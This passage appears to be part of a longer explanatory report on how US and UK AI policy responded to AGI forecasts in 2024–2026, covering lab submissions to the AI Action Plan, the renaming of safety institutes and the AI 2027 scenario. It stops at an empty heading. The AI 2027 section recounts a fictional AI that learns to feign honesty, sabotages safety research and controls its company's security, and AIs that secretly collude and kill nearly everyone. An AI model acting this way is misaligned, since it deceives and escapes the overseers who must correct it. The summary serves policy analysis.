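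Buchanan's view was also not necessarily the government's. A commenter on *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a discussion of the interview on the AI safety forum LessWrong, objected that a government is too large and diffuse to "know" anything so complicated. Another pointed out that the government in question was the previous administration. Both objections seem right. Sullivan, Buchanan's superior, had publicly left the question open, and neither the memorandum nor the rule committed any agency to a date. Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, replied in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* that the forecast itself was probably wrong.

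### What Trump kept

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day in office. Days later, in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under it. The review covered the memorandum, but Buchanan said in March that Trump had not repealed it. Biden's order on power and datacentres was also still in force then. In July, Trump replaced it with his own order on faster permits, which kept the policy but dropped most of the emphasis on clean energy. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reported that his AI plan that month also called for datacentres that could resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors".

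The diffusion rule never took practical effect. Two days before the 15 May 2025 deadline for complying with most of it, Trump's officials said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that they would not enforce it and promised a replacement. They argued that it would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and insulted dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Someone who expected AGI soon could have made the same objections. The officials still wanted to keep advanced chips from China, and on the same day they warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's chips and of letting American chips be used to train Chinese models.

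## What the labs told the new administration, mid-2024 to July 2025

From July 2024, while Biden's officials were still writing their strategy, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published essays and newspaper pieces on what was at stake in AI. They were addressing whoever would govern next. In February 2025 the Trump White House asked the public what its planned AI Action Plan should contain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google responded in March, and the White House released the plan on 23 July. Because the companies put their forecasts and requests in writing, both can be compared with what the government then did.

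### Two chief executives make their case

In his Washington Post piece of 25 July 2024, Altman described a choice between democratic AI led by the United States and authoritarian AI, and wrote that "there is no third option". He did not mention AGI, and the only future year in the piece is 2030, by which China aims to lead the world in AI. He asked for better security at AI companies, many more datacentres and power plants, clearer export rules and new international norms. He still wanted a dialogue with China, and suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), an interview about the piece, he complained that Washington was not showing "the level of seriousness that this warrants". He did not repeat his 2023 request for a licensing agency, and GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* described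 an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself.

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, is mostly about prosperity. He thought AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and then set the question of dates aside. Towards the end he turned to China, recommending that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in AI and share the benefits with countries that joined.

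Two weeks before Trump's inauguration, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) opened *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* with national security and offered the new president the chance of "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". They wrote that by 2027 AI would likely be smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields of science and engineering.

In February 2025, Amodei called the international AI summit in Paris a missed opportunity. He now expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He worried about whether democracies would stay ahead, security risks, including AI that acts autonomously, and disruption to jobs. He had already been concerned about China, but he emphasized a future without most diseases when addressing the general public and strategic advantage when addressing the incoming president.

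### Anthropic gives the White House a date

Anthropic gave the government its timeline directly in a submission of 6 March 2025. Anthropic (2025) defined powerful AI much as Amodei would in his January 2026 essay. Such a system would have Nobel-level ability in most disciplines, use every interface available to a person doing digital work, and work alone for days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary. It would also control laboratory equipment, robots and factory tools through digital connections.

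Anthropic's confidence varied from sentence to sentence. In the section with the definition, the company wrote that these systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which is an earliest date. On the first page it wrote without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", meaning before 20 January 2029. In the news post announcing the submission, it wrote that it expected powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027", and credited this to *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which Amodei had been much more cautious. Anthropic had shortened its own chief executive's estimates, as Senator Blumenthal had done in 2023.

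Anthropic still wanted export controls to widen the American lead over China, but it no longer mentioned the "breathing room" for strict domestic standards that Amodei had described to the Senate. It only hinted at loss of control, in the last item of a list on security, where it proposed a study of how to ensure "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models". The company ended with the hope that America would remain "dominant over China and our other adversaries".

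All three companies used the language of dominance from Trump's January order on AI. They did so partly out of politeness, since the White House had asked how to sustain American dominance. But it also shows that San Francisco was picking up language from Washington.

### OpenAI and Google leave the date out

Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the White House that the American AI industry was approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". He gave no date for AGI. The 2030 date is the Chinese target that Altman had cited, but an official reading quickly could easily take it for the date when the race to AGI would end.

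Lehane offered three trends instead of a forecast. A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, the cost of using a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, and the time AI needs to beat people on a new test had fallen from 20 years to one or two. The first trend means that each gain in intelligence costs much more than the last. If going from $100 million to $1 billion buys one step, the next step takes $10 billion and the one after that $100 billion. Lehane argued that the economic value of each step grows even faster. That may be true, but the trends don't show it, and a company raising very large sums would want people to believe it.

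Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) mentions AGI once, as a reason for the government to work on national security standards, and gives no date for it. Google thought policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" for too long.

Like Anthropic, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, included dates in its response. It cited forecasts of weaker forms of AGI as early as 2026 and of a strong form, able to assemble a car from written instructions, in 2030. The White House therefore had at least two sets of dates on file, though they were easy to miss among the 10,068 responses listed by NITRD, the federal office that published them.

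### The definition in December 2026

By December 2026, early in Anthropic's window, AI met much of the definition. Models could use computers much as office workers do, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In mathematics, they had arguably exceeded the definition. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes AI-written proofs, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, of a conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The models were weaker at inventing new methods for building AI. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), two leading models tried to match a recent training method that humans had developed and the models had not seen. They achieved 15% and 2% of its gain. There is less evidence that AI matched the best people in most other sciences, or that it could run laboratories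 and factories by itself. Anthropic's forecast was largely right about mathematics and software, but unproven for "most disciplines".

### What they asked for and what they got

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) contains more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies. The table compares them with the companies' main requests. Fair use is the American legal doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission.

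| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tests of models for security risks | Yes, and compulsory if evidence shows critical risks | Voluntary | Voluntary | Adopted, without compulsion |
| Chip controls on China | Tighten, and add Nvidia's H20 chip | Keep, and perhaps add chips for running models | "Balanced" controls | Altered: better enforcement and new controls on chipmaking parts, no mention of the H20 |
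| Chip sales to other countries | Keep Biden's diffusion rule and close gaps | Keep its three groups, enlarge the top one, drop national caps | Reconsider a rule that burdens cloud companies | Altered: packages of American AI for allies |
| Security of AI companies | Secret channels to intelligence agencies, faster clearances, new standards | Secret threat intelligence, faster clearances | More sharing of threats | Adopted in outline |
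| Intelligence on foreign AI projects | Make it a top priority | Compare American and foreign AI | No request | Adopted |
| Electricity | 50 more gigawatts by 2027, faster permits | New transmission law, tax credits, public guarantees | Faster permits, new transmission lines | Altered: faster permits and federal land, no target |
| State AI laws | No request | Override those on frontier models | Override those on frontier models | Altered: agencies may limit funds to states with burdensome rules |
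| Training on copyrighted work | No request | Protect fair use | Protect fair use | Absent |
| Government use of AI | Expand | Expand | Expand | Adopted |
| Data on AI and jobs | New survey questions, a study of the tax base | No request | No request | Mostly adopted, without the tax study |

On the day of publication, Anthropic wrote that many of the recommendations reflected its submission. That is a fair description but weak evidence of influence, because the other companies had asked for several of the same things and Biden's 2024 memorandum had already covered testing, theft, energy and adoption. The recommendation that best matches Anthropic's submission alone is to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. The best match for OpenAI's is new exemptions from environmental review for datacentres, but Trump's officials were already rewriting those review rules across the government.

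The plan also includes ideas the companies hadn't pushed. Officials wanted to explore features in advanced chips that verify which country the chips are in. Senator Tom Cotton was soon using this proposal to promote his own bill, according to Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*. Officials did not adopt Anthropic's most specific request, which concerned the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for sale to China. The administration had just reversed its own restrictions on that chip.

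OpenAI's two largest commercial requests were partly outside the president's power. Lehane admitted in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws, and the courts were still deciding whether fair use covered AI training. So the absence of these requests from the plan doesn't show that officials rejected them.

The companies had access to the administration, which Lehane called "incredibly accessible" in Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) credits David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan with drafting the plan. Both had come from venture capital and had little need of company submissions to know what Silicon Valley wanted. An account from either man of which submissions they used would be better evidence of the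 companies' influence than any similarity in wording between the submissions and the plan.

### A race without AGI

The Action Plan never mentions AGI and gives no date for any level of AI ability, although the administration had received Anthropic's forecast. It comes closest when it warns that the most powerful systems may pose new security risks "in the near future", such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

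America's AI Action Plan also describes AI as a race, but its reason differs from Aschenbrenner's. He argued that a short lead would be decisive because AI would start doing AI research. The plan's introduction argues that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The winner would gain from market share, as the owner of a popular operating system does, and this argument holds just as well if AI improves slowly. Lehane had also written about "winning diffusion", by which he meant getting as much of the world as possible to build on American AI.

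Other passages in America's AI Action Plan fit short timelines badly. The plan says the bottleneck is slow adoption of AI, especially by large organisations, and not necessarily the technology itself. It also promises that AI will complement people's work, not replace it. Someone who expected a country of geniuses in a datacentre by 2027 would be unlikely to write either sentence. The plan does hedge a little by calling for a research hub at the Labor Department to plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels", a modest version of the preparation Ben Buchanan had admitted was missing under Biden.

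America's AI Action Plan included some of the safety groups' concerns. It acknowledged that even experts often cannot explain why a model produces a particular output, and called for research on ways to control AI systems and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The stated reason was that the armed forces can't rely on systems they can't predict. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, told Transformer that the plan was a "missed opportunity" to discuss loss of control. The research would also be useful against that danger.

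At the launch event in Washington, called "Winning the AI Race", Sacks told the audience that the consequences of losing were "unthinkable". Jacob Helberg was on stage with him. Helberg was the member of the China commission who had said in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, and Trump had by then nominated him for a senior job at the State Department.

### Requests that don't need a forecast

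Most of the requests are poor evidence that the companies believed in short timelines, because a company that expected AGI in 2050 would also want cheap electricity, government contracts, foreign customers, freedom to train on copyrighted work and relief from fifty sets of state laws. OpenAI argued that if Chinese developers could use copyrighted data freely and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". The argument may be correct, but it also served OpenAI's interests, since the company was fighting copyright lawsuits.

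Anthropic's electricity target, fifty gigawatts by the end of 2027, is better evidence of how fast it expected AI to progress. Meeting it would have meant adding the equivalent of a large nuclear reactor about every three weeks. Anthropic derived the target from a projection that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027. A company that expected slow progress would not have asked for so much so soon, although any AI developer gains from plentiful power.

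The companies' positions on chips again mostly followed their interests. Anthropic sells no chips and competes with Chinese developers, so a ban on the H20 would have done it little harm beyond a loss of goodwill at Nvidia and the White House. Google, which sells cloud services around the world, disliked the diffusion rule. OpenAI wanted more countries in the group with the easiest access to chips, which would have meant more customers.

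A few requests did go against the companies' interests. Anthropic was willing to accept compulsory tests and told the government that its newest model showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. It also wanted better data on AI's effect on employment and a study of how AI might affect the tax base, neither of which is likely to make AI companies more popular. OpenAI suggested requiring AI companies to provide computing power to public universities. None of this would have been very expensive, but most of it had no obvious commercial motive, so it is some evidence of sincerity.

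The labs' sincerity had limits. Anthropic warned in its submission that authoritarian governments were courting American AI companies with cheap energy. But four months later, Transformer reported a leaked memo in which Amodei said the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Anthropic and OpenAI were also spending much more on influence. In the second quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying and OpenAI spent $620,000. Just Security had also reported a $1 million donation from Altman to Trump's inaugural fund.

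### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that companies shape rules to their own advantage. Vice President Vance made a version of this charge in Paris when he argued that heavy regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents", a line the Action Plan quotes. For example, if a set of safety tests costs $5 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the tests, while a company with $10 million would spend half. Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025.

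Anthropic replied that it wanted compulsory tests only if evidence showed critical risks to national security, and that the transparency standard it proposed in July 2025 would exempt smaller developers. This answers the charge fairly well for start-ups, but less convincingly for a mid-sized rival just above the threshold. The company would have to make the case again when Amodei's *Policy on AI Exponential* (2026) called for binding regulation.

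Companies can also capture policy by getting rules removed, and the evidence against OpenAI is stronger on this point. Fortune (2025) noted that Altman had repeatedly begged for regulation before his company asked Trump to protect it from state AI bills. Lehane proposed liability protection for companies that volunteered for federal testing, including exemption from state rules on frontier model security. He cited 781 state bills introduced that year, but that figure included every AI-related bill, whatever its subject.

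OpenAI argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, and that start-ups would get the same protection. These are reasonable arguments for a single national standard, but OpenAI proposed a voluntary arrangement instead. In 2023 Altman had told the Senate that AGI might take a long time and had asked for compulsory licences. By 2025 OpenAI was asking for less binding oversight, even though it reported that AGI was approaching.

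## From AI safety to AI security, 2025

While OpenAI was asking for less binding oversight, the British and American governments removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes. Britain had set up the first such institute in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including deliberate and accidental harms that could be physical, psychological, social or economic. This broad definition let people worried about biased software and people worried about extinction support the same institute, but it also gave opponents of either group a reason to distrust the word.

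In the text the White House published of Trump's 23 January 2025 order on AI leadership, the word "safe" appears only in the title of the Biden order that Trump had revoked. The new order made it policy to sustain American "dominance" in AI for the sake of "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". Trump also wanted AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". By bias, his officials meant political slant, whereas officials who worried about bias under Biden had mostly meant discrimination, for example in housing.

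### Vance in Paris

On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the AI Safety Summit that Britain had hosted in 2023. In the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), he said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He argued that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. His two main complaints were unrelated to whether people could lose control of AI. He said that regulation protects large companies, and he objected to politics in AI, citing image generators that had drawn George Washington as a black man.

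Vance did not mention AGI. He said that AI would "never replace human beings", and that industry leaders who talked about replacing workers "really miss the point". He had evidently heard some version of the labs' forecast and rejected it, at least in public.

Vance did think AI could be dangerous. He promised to stop authoritarian governments from stealing it, and to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". He ended by talking about the Marquis de Lafayette's sabre, which he had held the day before, and compared AI to weapons that are dangerous in the wrong hands and tools of liberty in the right ones. The comparison suits the race framing because a sabre never acts by itself, so the danger depends only on who holds it. He also said that safety concerns would not all "go out the window".

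### Britain keeps loss of control

Three days later Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed his country's institute the AI Security Institute. Vance's speech probably didn't cause this. Kyle also announced a new team on criminal misuse, run with the interior ministry, and an agreement with Anthropic on public services, and governments rarely arrange such things in three days. Trump's election could have influenced him, as could his own government's January plan to get economic growth from AI. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, thought the institute's revised mission was part of a strategy of aligning with Trump. Britain and the United States had just refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration.

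Meyer also reported that the institute no longer seemed to focus on AI running out of control. That was a natural reading of the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which mentions weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images but not loss of control. Kyle did raise it in his speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, saying that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems, "particularly Artificial General Intelligence (AGI), would be catastrophic". He gave no date for AGI. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) repeated in a letter to a parliamentary committee that risks might come "from the models themselves".

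In 2023 ministers had defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack or theft, but Kyle used the term to mean protecting the country from what AI systems, or people using them, might do. His meaning easily covers loss of control, which has little to do with the earlier one.

The institute's work on bias ended, although effects on society, including discrimination, privacy and damage to democracy, had been one of its four original testing priorities. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, insisted that it had focused on security "from the start", which is true of most of its work but not of its work on these effects. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research group, told Meyer it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms. Kyle's letter pointed to his department's other programmes, such as a competition for ways to reduce discrimination.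 Those programmes are some help, but funding solutions is different from having government scientists test the leading models for discrimination.

### Washington drops the word

The American institute first came close to disappearing. In February 2025, reporters learned that the administration planned to fire as many as 500 people at NIST, the institute's parent agency. The plan targeted staff still on probation, who made up most of the institute because it was so new (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*). The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had already announced her departure. The institute narrowly escaped the worst of the cuts.

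In March, NIST sent the institute's outside research partners a new agreement. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, a reprint of a Wired report, NIST deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, along with work on labelling AI-made content. It asked them instead to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The last five words come almost unchanged from Trump's January order, so officials were clearly repeating the president's language. The agreement doesn't show what the scientists then did.

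The new name seems to have been undecided until shortly before the announcement. On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the planned name kept the word "safety" and that a draft announcement left the institute's duties largely unchanged. Five days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.

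Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. This was an odd description of the institute, which had never had the power to regulate or censor anyone. He had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing in January. He may have been criticising Biden's AI policy in general, or choosing words the White House would like.

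The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives CAISI six tasks. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with companies and test their models for dangers to national security. Its new tasks would include assessing the models of America's adversaries, looking for backdoors in them, tracking "the state of international AI competition", and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

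The table compares the two institutes. The figures for Britain after the change come from the AI Security Institute itself, and the details of the earlier American agreements come from NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

| | Britain before | Britain after | United States before | United States after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Weapons, hacking, safeguards, loss of control, effects on society | The same without bias, plus crime | Weapons, hacking, models that act alone or build other models | "Demonstrable risks" such as weapons and hacking, plus adversaries' models |
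| Staff | The research team of an earlier taskforce | More than 100 technical staff | Mostly recent hires on probation | None given in the announcement |
| Budget | £100 million to start | £66 million a year | $10 million promised by Senator Schumer | None given in the announcement |
| Company testing | Promises of priority access | Access to leading models before release | Voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary agreements |

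Britain's £100 million was a starting fund, not an annual amount, so the table does not show a budget cut. The institute also kept its standing. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported, and a minister told the House of Lords that it would become part of the prime minister's office, according to Computer Weekly. CAISI grew only in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the administration and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models.

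The most important word in Lutnick's list may be "demonstrable". Officials can demonstrate that a model helps with hacking by testing it on a hacking task. The danger that worries people with short timelines mostly doesn't exist yet, and they want the government to watch for it before anyone can demonstrate it. Biden's 2024 memorandum had told the institute to check whether models could automate the development of other dangerous models. Lutnick's list omits this, although "such as" leaves room for it. Recursive self-improvement, the mechanism behind much of the San Francisco forecast, thus dropped out of the American institute's published programme, while the British institute's still includes studying how well AI systems can do their own AI research.

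### "A gift to China"

When the American institute seemed about to close, its defenders chose arguments that the new administration might accept. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a group that describes its mission as reducing AI's catastrophic risks. He warned that the country would lose the "eyes and ears" it needed to spot nuclear and biological dangers, doing immense harm to national security. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the cuts "a gift to China". Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which works mainly on civil liberties, pointed out that closing the institute would not make American companies more competitive. None of the three mentioned losing control of AI in the remarks Meyer quoted.

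These are different people from the scientists and executives who signed the extinction statement in 2023, so the contrast is only suggestive. Organizations that made proposals both before and after the change of government provide better evidence. Gladstone AI proposed licences in 2024 and ways to secure a national superintelligence project in 2025. Anthropic, whose chief executive had asked the Senate for time to impose strict standards, put control of AI agents last in a list of security measures in its March 2025 submission. Both came to treat loss of control as one security problem among several, alongside espionage and theft.

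The shift to security language may have been sincere. An AI system that copies itself onto other computers against its owner's wishes is a security problem, and Green-Lowe still referred to "AI safety" in his group's written statement on the cuts. Advocates usually choose arguments their audience cares about, but the audience may then accept only those arguments. An official who saves an institute because it can detect biological weapons, for example, has no particular reason to let it study whether models deceive their developers.

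Alignment research acquired a military justification in much the same way. An AI that ignores its developer's intentions may also ignore a military commander's, and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 used this argument to support research on control and interpretability. It is unclear whether advocates suggested the argument to the drafters, and defence researchers had wanted predictable machines long before AGI became a concern. The UK government made a more commercial case when it launched the Alignment Project, a fund offering grants of up to £1 million, and promised "safe, controllable AI that can be deployed with confidence".

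The military case only partly matches the original worry. A defence buyer wants a system that follows orders under conditions the buyer can test, but many alignment researchers fear a system capable enough to behave well in tests and differently afterwards. Even a perfectly obedient AI could give its owner too much power, which is the other danger Amodei describes.

### What the security label permits

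In the 1990s, the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues in Copenhagen used the term securitisation for what happens when leaders present an issue as a matter of survival. Someone in authority declares that a threat endangers something people value, such as the state. If the audience agrees, which it may not, the authority can justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as emergency powers, secrecy or acting without a vote. The theory is about what leaders can do by declaring a threat, and the threat may be entirely real.

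By this standard, Biden's 2023 order was a better example of securitisation than either renaming. Biden used defence powers to demand safety reports that Congress had not required. Lutnick's complaint about regulation "under the guise of national security" is roughly the one a critic of securitisation would make. In 2025 both governments used the language of security but demanded almost nothing exceptional from their own companies. Kyle promised that testing was "not a barrier to market access", and Lutnick kept it voluntary. The exceptional measures, above all chip export controls, applied to foreigners. Kyle introduced some secrecy, saying that Britain would share its model test results with allies but could not discuss them in public.

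Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the new wording had preserved the American institute's work. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, its spokesman, MacKenzie, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In Britain, the work on catastrophic risks has largely survived, given the British institute's money, staff and continuing research on control. The American case is harder to judge. CAISI was still there when the administration wanted models tested in 2026, which matters a great deal because a government can't assemble such a team in a few weeks. But it had escaped the worst cuts months before it lost the word "safety", so the new name can't have saved it then, though the security arguments might have.

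Others argue that the change of name marked a change of purpose. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, described a turn from reducing long-term risk towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objected to the British institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, arguing that advanced AI has weaknesses that could themselves threaten national security. Carvao's description fits Washington better than London. In May 2026, NIST moved further in that direction by dropping "safety" from the name of its consortium of outside partners and giving the group new goals of innovation and adoption (The National, 2026). Yet NIST also restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security. Both governments kept working on weapons risks through every change of name,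 but dropped fairness.

None of these decisions required a belief about when AGI would arrive. Dislike of Biden's policies is enough to explain the American changes, and Kyle's mention of AGI shows only that he took the idea seriously. The change from "safety" to "security" mattered more for the framing of AI as a race. Security usually implies an enemy, while safety also covers accidents, and three of CAISI's six tasks concern foreign rivals or governments. Those tasks can still be useful. A hospital running a free Chinese model would want to know whether it contains a backdoor, and the China commission would have benefited from better evidence before it called for a Manhattan Project in 2024.

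In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open models were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. For an official who expects AGI soon and worries about control, a lead that small leaves little time for caution. An official who worries mainly about China could use the same figure to argue for going faster.

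## AI 2027, the vice president and Congress, 2025

On 3 April 2025, seven weeks after Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, five writers published AI 2027, a story about how the next few years of AI might go. In one of its two endings, the US government keeps using an AI system it has reason to distrust because it fears falling behind China, and almost everyone dies. Vance said in May that he had read the story. In June members of Congress heard similar arguments at a hearing on China, and in December Congress included a provision on AGI in the annual defence bill.

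*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) called it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, which had defended the American safety institute in February 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes Dean as a budding expert in AI hardware.

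AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the roles of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people, according to its foreword. The authors considered the story their best guess, but only "one of many possible futures".

### From coding to superintelligence in nine months

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI systems that are especially good at AI research and uses each one to help make the next. AI 2027 measures the resulting speedup by how many weeks of ordinary progress in algorithms OpenBrain makes in one week.

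| Date in the story | System | What it can do | Weeks of ordinary progress per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Speeds up programmers who manage it closely | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches the best research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than anyone, faster and more cheaply | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | Does most of OpenBrain's research | 10 |
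| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any human | 50 |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 | Far surpasses the best humans at every mental task | Not given |

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027, which do the work of 50,000 top programmers at 30 times human speed. Research goes only four times faster, because experiments still need chips and extra coding helps less and less. AI 2027 also assumes that better algorithms supply only about half of ordinary progress, and that the other half comes from growth in computing power, which AI does not yet speed up. Making algorithms improve ten times faster therefore makes overall progress about (10 + 1) / 2, or 5.5, times faster.

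In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner had assumed a tenfold speed-up. In AI 2027, OpenBrain passes that in June and reaches fiftyfold by September, which makes the scenario a considerably more extreme version of his argument. AI 2027 describes this part as much less certain than its forecasts for 2025 and 2026. The progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so it could take ten weeks or five years.

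Loss of control comes from how OpenBrain trains its systems. It rewards Agent-4 mostly for succeeding at difficult tasks and can reward honesty only where someone can check the answer, so Agent-4 learns to look honest. Researchers become suspicious when they add random noise to copies of Agent-4 and some of the copies' safety work improves, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage that work. They have no proof, and by then Agent-4 also runs the company's computer security.

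### The White House keeps going

In the story, China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. Its leader merges the country's AI research in mid-2026, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2. The American president orders retaliatory cyberattacks, which do little damage. He considers nationalising OpenBrain, but his advisers from the technology industry talk him out of it. By August the White House has asked the Pentagon for plans to attack Chinese datacentres. A much smaller group of officials plans for an AI escaping control, which they think is unlikely. China wants an arms control treaty but makes no progress with American diplomats.

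In October a whistleblower tells the press about Agent-4, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using it. OpenBrain's Chinese rival is two months behind. In the AI Futures Project's "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. China later offers major concessions in exchange for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees. In 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a peace deal that secretly serves only themselves, and in 2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

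*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) recounts the "slowdown" ending, in which OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is working against it and shuts it down. The authors recommended neither this ending nor the other one. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the authors' 2026 sequel, sum up the other ending as human extinction and the slowdown as an irreversible concentration of power.

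Aschenbrenner had started from much the same premises and concluded that the United States had to protect and extend its lead. In AI 2027, the American lead is too short to be of much use, and the country's leaders treat that as a reason not to stop AI development.

### The year in the title

AI 2027 was named for the year its authors thought most likely, but their median forecasts were later. Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, less than two months before publication, partly because Lifland and a colleague had studied the gap between doing well on tests and doing real work. The foreword did not explain the difference between the most likely year and the medians until November 2025.

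The table shows their medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The figures come from AI Futures Project, except those for April 2026, which follow from a later update that moved both medians about a year and a half earlier.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
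| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland's first delay came partly from corrections to the authors' model and partly from evidence that AI tools had been slowing some programmers down. The forecasts moved earlier again because AI systems got better at coding faster than the authors expected. In its April 2026 update, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo now estimated that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 4 months, rather than every 5.5. At that rate, a sixteenfold increase takes 16 months instead of 22.

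Later in 2026, AI Futures Project again moved its forecasts slightly earlier and estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027. AI 2027 had been about right that the best Chinese models would be roughly six months behind. But the group saw no sign that China had merged its AI companies or made computing power a top national priority, as it does in the story in mid-2026.

These revisions matter less for policy than the headlines suggested, though they look erratic to outsiders. Kokotajlo's median stayed between 2028 and the end of 2030 throughout. A government that would prepare for either date should prepare for both, because the slowest measures, such as securing datacentres against foreign spies, would need to start now in either case.

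### What Vance told Douthat

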